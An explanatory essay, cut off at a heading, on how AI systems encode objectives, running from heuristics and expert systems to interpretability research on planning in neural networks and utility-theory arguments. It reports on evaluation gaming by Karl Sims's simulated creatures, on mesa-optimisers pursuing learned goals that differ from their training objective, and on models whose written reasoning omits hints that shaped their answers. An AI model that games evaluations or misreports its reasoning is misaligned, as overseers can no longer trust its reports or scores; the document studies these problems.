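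Take-the-best does worse when examples are plentiful, or when several independent cues of similar strength point against the top one, as in the warehouse example. Gigerenzer and his colleagues accept, in a passage Collins quotes in *The power of heuristics*, that only some simple heuristics will do well in any given environment. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and equal weighting are extreme cases of regression with strong prior assumptions, and that the best results came from methods in between, which gave weak evidence less weight without discarding it. So the simple rules did better in 1999 partly because they were compared with a form of regression that had no protection against overfitting small samples.

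### Expert systems

Take-the-best uses only a handful of cues. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built far more ambitious programs called expert systems, in which they tried to capture a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules.

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s, had about 500 rules for identifying bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. Under one rule, a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium in a patient with weakened defences counted as evidence of strength 0.6 for *Pseudomonas*. A separate program, the inference engine, worked backwards. To decide whether the infection was *Pseudomonas*, it found the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions, using further rules or asking the doctor. The strengths measured belief in a diagnosis, not the value of an outcome. The choice of rules reflected whatever the team thought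 about the harm of a missed infection compared with the harm of an unnecessary drug.

MYCIN performed well within its field. In a comparison published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of its treatments for a set of meningitis cases acceptable, while five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. But it could fail on cases its designers had not planned for. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of dehydration. MYCIN's rules linked bacteria to drugs and left out the need to keep the patient alive during treatment, because every doctor already knows it.

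Expert systems are brittle, meaning that they perform well on the cases their authors foresaw but fail abruptly on others, with no sign that anything is wrong. A person who meets a strange case can fall back on general knowledge of how bodies work. An expert system contains specialists' conclusions from that knowledge but very little of the knowledge itself, much like the robot's two-in-fifteen rule.

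Adding rules helps a program handle new cases but makes it harder to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to choose the parts for customers' computers. XCON started in 1980 with under 1,000 rules and had more than 10,000 by the end of the decade, and engineers had to keep revising a large share of them as the products changed. Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, decided that such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by hand. It ran for decades without producing anything like general intelligence.

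Hand-written rules let a program show how it reached a recommendation, an advantage that later methods lost. When MYCIN recommended a drug, the doctor could ask why, and MYCIN would list the rules it had used.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought AI researchers had started with the wrong problems. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move around in them, and comparatively little time to get from there to language and medicine. Brooks inferred that moving around was the hard part. From 1986 he built robots modelled on simple animals. They had no central map, plan or goal, and he argued that they didn't need a model of the world because they could keep sensing the world directly.

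His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest steered it away from any obstacle its sonar detected, more strongly the closer the obstacle was. The second picked a random direction every few seconds, making the robot wander. The third picked out distant places and steered towards them. All three ran at once. A higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower one did not depend on it to work, so if the third layer broke down, the robot still wandered without hitting anything.

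A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. Its parts barely communicated. The arm began to reach when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Brooks insisted that observers supply descriptions such as "Herbert wanted the can", and that nothing inside the robot corresponds to them.

Brooks copied the order in which animal abilities evolved and the direct link between an insect's senses and its reflexes, but not any particular nervous system. The objective is hard to find in the finished robot because the designer expressed it through the wiring, which determines which layers may override others, and through judgements of whether tests had gone well. The priorities among layers partly replace the relative utilities of an explicit maximiser, but they are fixed. If "keep away from people"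 always overrides "go to the packing bench", a robot in a crowded aisle may never arrive, because no part of it compares a late parcel with a small risk of a bump.

The approach succeeded commercially. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, the first of which descended from these designs. The designs suit floor cleaning because a robot can sense dirt and walls as it reaches them. The philosopher David Kirsh objected in 1991 that many tasks depend on things a robot can't currently sense, such as a parcel promised for tomorrow, and so require some kind of internal representation. His objection has held up fairly well, since most robots now combine fast reflexes with a map and a planner.

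### Evolution as a design method

Evolutionary algorithms copy natural selection. The engineer starts with a set of candidate designs, scores each one, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest. The engineer then repeats the cycle, without needing to know why a design works.

Simulated evolution could have produced the two in the warehouse robot's two-in-fifteen rule. The engineer gives each of twenty simulated robots a random number between 0 and 15 and sends it on a few thousand trips, down aisles with varying chances of a blockage. The engineer then discards the ten slowest robots and copies the ten fastest, moving some of the copies' numbers up or down by one. After a few dozen rounds, most of the numbers will be close to two, though nobody has calculated the point at which the two routes take the same time. If clearing a blockage now takes 10 minutes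 instead of 30, the engineer changes that figure and reruns the simulation, and the numbers settle near six.

The objective, simulated travel time, is stated exactly, but it stays in the engineer's computer, and the robot in the warehouse gets only the number. Nature has no equivalent score, because animals that leave more offspring become more common without anyone measuring them. An engineer must write down what counts as success and can get it wrong.

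NASA used the method to design a small antenna for its Space Technology 5 satellites, which flew in 2006. The program scored each candidate by simulating its signal, and the best-scoring design looked like a bent paper clip. When the planned orbit changed and the first design no longer suited it, the engineers changed the score and had a new antenna in about a month. In the 1990s Karl Sims, a computer artist, applied the method to simulated creatures. He scored them on speed, hoping that they would learn to walk, but some scored well by growing tall and falling over. This is an early case of evaluation gaming, which means raising the evaluator's score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

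### Neural networks

An artificial neural network borrows less from biology than its name suggests. Each unit computes

$$y = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first such units on nerve cells in 1943. The idea that learning changes the strength of connections also came from the study of brains, and the layout of some image-recognition networks came from experiments on the visual system of cats. But real neurons send timed pulses and depend on a great deal of chemistry that this calculation leaves out.

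The usual method of training neural networks has no established counterpart in the brain. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose a network with one weight predicts a trip's duration as *w* times the distance. With *w* = 3 and a distance of 4, it predicts 12 minutes, but the trip takes 10. The squared error is 4, and it rises at a rate of 16 per unit of *w*. Lowering *w* by one hundredth of that rate gives 2.84, and the prediction falls to 11.36 minutes. The same method adjusts billions of weights in a large network.

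When a network is trained, the objective is the error that training reduces. As with an evolved design, the finished product needn't contain the objective, and nobody writes its rules. Scientific American describes a case from the early 1990s, when a network that Dean Pomerleau had trained to steer a vehicle went wrong as it approached a bridge. A network spreads what it has learned across its weights, so he couldn't look up the reason. He found only after a lot of testing that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside, which the bridge didn't have. The network was as brittle as MYCIN, but the people who wrote MYCIN's rules could have read them and seen what was missing.

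### The dispute over biology as a guide

Supporters of neural networks have often cited the brain as a reason to expect them to become intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued against this in *Failure by Analogy* (2008). He asked why anyone should compare a network to a human brain when earthworms have neurons too. A typical network of the time, he wrote, resembled biology about as closely as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains may work well because natural selection improved them for so long, and that neurons may merely be the material evolution had to use. He contrasted the argument from the brain with the reasoning of the Wright brothers, who studied birds but calculated whether their aircraft would fly without relying on its resemblance to one.

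Yudkowsky allowed that analogies can help people think of ideas. They work well in mathematics, because a mathematician can then prove what the analogy suggested. Several readers replied that engineers use biology the same way, for example by guessing that flapping wings will work and then testing the guess. Yudkowsky's objection applies to people who don't test their guesses.

A few weeks later, Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) dealt with people who admire neural networks because nobody knows how they solve problems. Not knowing how an AI works "is not good. It is bad", he answered, since its builders then have no grounds for predicting that it will do anything good. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence:

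- matching the brain's computing power and running the best available neural networks on it
- waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- typing in enough common-sense facts
- duplicating a brain part by part
- evolving an AI

He said that the last two would work eventually, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. The economist Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone who hopes for a few great insights should ask how often such insights have occurred in AI. Yudkowsky didn't think that intelligence was one neat formula either, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) had described it as many specialised processes that depend on one another.

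In 2023, after neural networks had succeeded, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope cited the 2008 arguments as a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's later ones. Pope wrote that learning theorists had once given confident reasons why large networks must fail, and that Yudkowsky seemed to share their view. Pope also reversed the argument about resemblance to the brain. The researchers who built language models were mostly not trying to copy the brain. They tried whatever might work on language and ended up with a system that learns mainly by prediction and a little from reward, which is roughly how Pope believes the brain learns. Methods that imitate real neurons more closely have mostly done worse. If he is right, researchers reached the resemblance by finding what worked, without having to assume it at the start.

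Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he rejected the inference "It resembles a brain, so it will think", not neural networks themselves. They argue that the inference is bad even if the network does turn out to think. They also point out that when the admirer of neural networks told him that such networks solve problems, he didn't deny it, but said it was dangerous not to know how.

The defence works for *Failure by Analogy* but less well for the other writings. In another essay from the same period, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should expect a neural network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to one another, which goes well beyond rejecting an inference. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* compares AI researchers to people trying to build a flying machine without a concept of lift. That comparison is about what researchers can achieve, not only about safety, and readers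 took it that way at the time. *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later forum post, summarises the essay as saying that real progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. One critic replied that the Montgolfier brothers flew their balloon even though they believed that smoke lifted it. Yudkowsky has since described his doubts about how far deep learning would go as a wrong prediction.

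His point about safety doesn't depend on the forecast. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates it for current systems. It compares ChatGPT with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People wrote Deep Blue's code by hand, so they can inspect any part of it to see what it does. ChatGPT may never have a short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places. The page concludes that intelligence doesn't have to be messy, and that making something like ChatGPT superintelligent would be an extremely bad idea. The comparison is a little unfair, since Deep Blue only played chess and nobody has hand-written a program with a range close to ChatGPT's.

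The same page argues that intelligence must have principles that people can learn, because the brains that evolved to make stone axes also went on to design nuclear reactors. This argument from biology also has a gap. Pope would agree that brains are general, but he thinks the generality comes from a simple learning process applied to complicated data, in which case understanding the process might reveal little about any particular mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the whole book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Pope rejects Yudkowsky's comparison between training an AI and the evolution of human desires, but uses the way people acquire values as a model for AI. Both sides reason from biology when it suits them, and it is still fair to apply the 2008 test to each by asking whether the argument would hold without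 the comparison to an animal.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems. He said this helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power, namely search and learning, then overtake it. In chess, programs based on deep search beat programs based on human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on data beat rules about words and the human vocal tract. The same happened in Go and computer vision. As computing power got cheaper, methods that could use more of it kept improving, while the hand-built knowledge stayed the same.

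The bias-variance arithmetic explains part of this. The robot that assumed 10 minutes did better until the ninth trip and worse afterwards. A hand-written rule is most useful when data is scarce, and researchers in the 1970s had very little data and slow computers. Sutton and Gigerenzer disagree less than they seem to, because Gigerenzer's rules did better on data sets with a few dozen examples, while Sutton was writing about fields with millions.

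Sutton's advice is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, and wanted researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe them and to build only methods that can discover those contents.

However, search and learning both need a score. Pope makes this point about AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned go without studying human games. The rules of go determine who has won, so the program could play and score millions of games by itself. In work such as scientific discovery, where nobody can score millions of results automatically, people still have to supply either examples or a judgement of what is good, and an error in either affects everything the system learns.

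Brooks replied to Sutton within days. He wrote that the image-recognition networks Sutton praised also contained human knowledge, because their designers had built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. In his view, people had stopped writing rules and started designing networks and collecting data, which is also a way of putting in what they know.

A newer objection concerns language models, and Sutton raised part of it himself. In a 2025 interview, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation, as his essay recommended, but also enormous amounts of human knowledge. He therefore expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error,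 because evolution supplied most of the ability. Karpathy regards training on internet text as a crude substitute for that inheritance.

Hanson had said something similar in 2008, when he defended the idea behind Cyc. He argued that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and that feeding raw data into a clever design would never be enough. He was right that the content mattered, but AI systems got it from ordinary text that people had written for one another, and nobody had to turn it into rules first.

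## Whether trained networks use rules of thumb or search

A network trained to drive the warehouse robot with rewards for quick deliveries might learn thousands of narrow associations, such as "slow down near the loading door", or it might learn a procedure that predicts where each route leads and compares the results. Both could receive the same reward in training and then behave differently when conditions change, as the two-in-fifteen rule and the maximiser did.

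### Mesa-optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights. A trained network that also searches in this way is a mesa-optimiser (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The training score is the base objective, and the objective the network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective.

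A mesa-optimiser is roughly an explicit maximiser that nobody programmed, though it need not weigh outcomes by their probability. Whether a system counts as one depends on its mechanism rather than its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching.

Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. During training, an agent that aims for doors earns the same reward as one that aims for red things. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent might head efficiently for the red objects. A network of heuristics could also fail in that maze, but an agent that searches would plan competently to reach the red objects instead of the door.

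### When search is worth learning

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training gains nothing by producing a search. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to pay off in varied environments, and they gave a toy model of the trade-off:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

*N* is the number of different situations the network might face, each needing its own policy. *P* is the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The network itself performs *x* bits of optimisation whenever it acts, and training must use f(x) bits to produce a network that can do so. The remaining *P* − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics and must be divided among all *N* situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in.

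Suppose each bit of search takes 20 bits of training. If the robot will work in 10 different warehouses, using those 20 bits for heuristics adds two bits per warehouse, while using them for search adds one. With 100 warehouses, heuristics add only a fifth of a bit per warehouse, and search still adds one. The two are equal at 20 warehouses. The model treats the warehouses as having nothing in common, which understates the value of heuristics, since slowing down near the loading door probably helps in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their assumptions are questionable.

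"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes several influences on whether a trained network uses search or rules of thumb. Pressure to keep the network simple favours search, because one search procedure can replace a long list of responses. A penalty on running time favours rules of thumb, because much of the computation can be done during training. Memory for intermediate results makes search easier to learn. Training usually changes weights in small steps that each improve the score, so it may never find a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

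In 2019, some researchers thought most networks were collections of tuned heuristics. But they predicted that if a network could learn to play chess well without an external search program, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

### Arithmetic by a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" when they must answer immediately. They examined four models, focusing on Meta's Llama3-8B. A model might use a general procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn, or it might have memorised the answers.

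They first located the relevant parts of each network by activation patching. This means running the network on one problem, replacing one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how much the answer shifts. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, performed nearly all of the computation.

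Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to types like these. Together, such rough cues can produce an exact answer that no single neuron calculates. If one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for 130 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely.

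The researchers switched these neurons off to check that the model relied on them. Removing every neuron of one type cut accuracy on the problems matching that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, far lower than removing the same number at random. This was true at every stage of training they checked, so the heuristics had not replaced an earlier method.

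Later studies found similar parts but described the whole computation differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in very different text, such as when the model used a journal's volume number to work out its year of publication. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So a rule of thumb inside a network can perform a narrow calculation that is useful in many contexts.

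*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a neater mechanism, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation, much as moving a clock's hand forward five hours from nine gives two. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for each digit position and concludes that there is no unified account yet. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes models' comparisons of measurements to a weighted combination of cues, but warns that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own work, because they had chosen the categories of heuristic themselves. They added that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Their experiments show that the neurons affect the answers, but not whether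 a neater description would fit the same neurons.

### Chess without search at play time

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They had Stockfish, the conventional chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine about 8,864 days. They then trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. A short program evaluates every legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

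The table compares their largest network with other players, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs.

| Player | Searches while playing | Puzzles solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight network | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
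| Leela, value network only | no | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. Against other programs it reached only 2299, perhaps because people resign lost positions while programs play on, or because programs are better at punishing its occasional tactical mistakes. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network had not simply memorised them.

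The phrase "without search" can mislead, because training compressed the results of a huge amount of searching by Stockfish into the network. The finished player also compares all its legal moves by their estimated chance of winning, so it is an explicit maximiser that looks one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues removed the search program but did not look for a search inside the network. In a smaller experiment, networks with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles, while networks with two layers and the same number of weights solved 55%. One would expect this if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation, but depth could help for other reasons.

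The lack of an explicit plan caused trouble in won positions. When several moves had a winning chance near 100%, the player might switch from one way of winning to another on the next move, and sometimes the game ended in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A few months later, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a chess network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the part of Leela that proposes moves, with Leela's search program switched off. This network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could see which squares affected its choice. They selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not, assuming that simple heuristics would fail on these. Each solution begins with a move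 by the player, a reply by the opponent and a second move by the player.

If the network looks ahead, information about the player's second move should influence its choice of the first. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching, which meant replacing the activity on the square where the second move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, this reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, patching the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37%.

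They also found a component that often carried information from the second move's landing square back to the first's. They cut that link by setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Blocking information about what the piece could do after the second move had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test.

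Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model used to read information from a network's activity. It identified where the player's second move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

So the network represents a future move and uses it, which partly supports the 2019 prediction. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search would, and they deliberately chose positions that were hard to judge by rules of thumb. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly with the position.

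*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead had failed there or had been overridden by something else. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "learned priors override look-ahead". An engineer who finds a search inside a network therefore can't assume that the search controls the output.

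### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of the game or a search program. Its network processes each position three times before every move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had expected that kind of memory to favour learned search.

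Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and acted on them. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. The directions they read usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of processing, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

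The researchers then edited the plans. In levels specially built with a short and a long route, the agent normally took the short one. They used the patterns the probes had learned to change the network's activity so that it represented "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

| Edit to the last layer | Success with learned patterns | Success with random patterns |
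|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which it seems to give up a blocked route or assign a box to a different target. The experiments also did not find a number for how good each outcome would be. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the agent looks more goal-based than utility-based.

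Related work suggests that a network's size limits how far ahead it can plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a smaller version also represents a plan, but only for the short term. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which analyses the planning mechanism, reports that the larger version solves 4.7% more levels if it first gets extra processing time. All these networks were trained on puzzles where planning is nearly essential, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

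### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they may still need to plan, because the right next word can depend on a later one. One of Anthropic's researchers, whose remarks appear in the forum post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gave the example of naming someone who studies the stars. To begin the answer with "An" rather than "A", a model must already have predicted that the next word will be "astronomer".

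Lindsey and colleagues looked for planning over a longer stretch of text. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the model improvised, it would choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable things such as words or sounds. They used it to suggest explanations of the model's behaviour, then tested them by altering the real network.

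Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. When they tried a similar edit at different places in the original couplet, it had an effect only at the line break.

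These results meet the standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which requires the model to represent a future word in advance and that representation to influence the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model may have improvised the other poems, or the method may have missed the plans.

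Studies of other models have had mixed results. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was clearer in larger models. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion weights, relied on that activity. In the others, the information was present but they found no sign that it controlled the rhyme, so a successful probe isn't enough to establish planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two older models. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break, while its counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B is not.

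*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports more evidence of planning in Qwen-3. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second. However, the study found no backward planning, in which the chosen word shapes the words before it. Its results may differ from Ma and Rui's because its edits were stronger. It multiplied the new rhyme's features by seven, while Ma and Rui substituted activity of ordinary strength, and a large enough edit can produce effects that don't occur in normal use.

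Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining rough cues, but it also picks some rhymes a line in advance. A model that does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics may therefore still plan in other tasks. The rhyme experiments show planning over about half a dozen words, but not that the model has a goal beyond finishing the couplet or a utility function that it applies to everything it writes.

### Reasoning in text

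Since 2024, AI companies have trained language models to write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. This makes search much easier, because a model can write down a partial result and continue from it instead of fitting the whole calculation into one pass through its layers. When asked about the warehouse, such a model can calculate the average time for each of the two routes and choose the quicker one. This is an expected-utility calculation written in words, even if the network does each piece of arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.

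Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) how much search can help a language model. They tested GPT-4 on the game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A program had GPT-4 propose and rate several next steps, then kept the five most promising. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning.

In that experiment, people had written the search program. Models trained by reward can learn to do some of the searching themselves. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025 and trained mainly by reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes stops, identifies a mistake and tries another approach, which they compare to how their Sokoban agent revises its plans. The model's learned heuristics determine which options it writes down, how it rates them and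 when it stops. AlphaZero's network also guided a search, but people had programmed the rules for comparing moves.

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than a network's activity, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they had found a different process inside the network. It gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also leave things out. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, models received hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model can't solve the problem without writing down the intermediate steps.

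Even when the text is accurate, the standard it describes may apply only to the current task. A model can compare routes by travel time in one conversation and by battery use in the next because the users asked for different things. Researchers have to compare its choices across many tasks to find out whether it also has stable preferences of its own.

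## Whether systems built from heuristics behave like utility maximisers

Some theorists expect capable AI systems to end up choosing like expected-utility maximisers even if engineers build them entirely from heuristics. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and add that agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they value. They conclude that capable systems will become consistent to avoid these losses, and so will eventually act as though they had a single goal, even if nobody gave them one.

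### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so a trip down the warehouse's short aisle is a lottery between 10 minutes and 40. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
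- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, adding the same chance of some third lottery to both does not change that.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One proof constructs this function by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability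 *p* and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that *p* exists. Independence then allows one to replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, leaving only the best and worst outcomes. The agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best outcome the greater chance.

For the original warehouse robot, the best trip takes 10 minutes and the worst takes 40. Suppose a gamble gives the 10-minute trip with probability *p* and the 40-minute trip otherwise. The robot is indifferent between this gamble and a certain 14-minute trip when 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 14, so *p* is 26/30 and a 14-minute trip has a utility of about 0.87. The gamble's chance of a 40-minute trip is then 4 in 30, the same as the chance of a blockage at which the two routes tied.

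Nothing in the theorem explains why an agent would satisfy the axioms to begin with.

### Money pumps

The usual explanation for why a system would satisfy the expected-utility axioms is that violating them leads to losses. Suppose a robot compares charging docks in pairs on three criteria and prefers whichever dock is better on two of the three.

| Dock | Nearness | Charging speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
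| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Dock A beats B on nearness and speed, B beats C on nearness and quietness, and C beats A on speed and quietness. The robot therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose each move uses one unit of charge. Starting at A, the robot moves to C, then to B, then back to A, using three units. It will repeat this cycle until the battery is flat. If somebody else sold it the moves at one unit each, the seller would gain three units per cycle, so philosophers call the arrangement a money pump.

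Each of the robot's comparisons looks sensible, and an engineer could easily write a rule that produces them. An explicit maximiser that gives each dock a fixed number cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

But the engineer could also stop the loss by adding another rule, such as "never return to a dock you have left in the same break". The robot would then move at most twice. Its preferences would still be circular, and it would still have no utility function.

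### Omohundro's prediction

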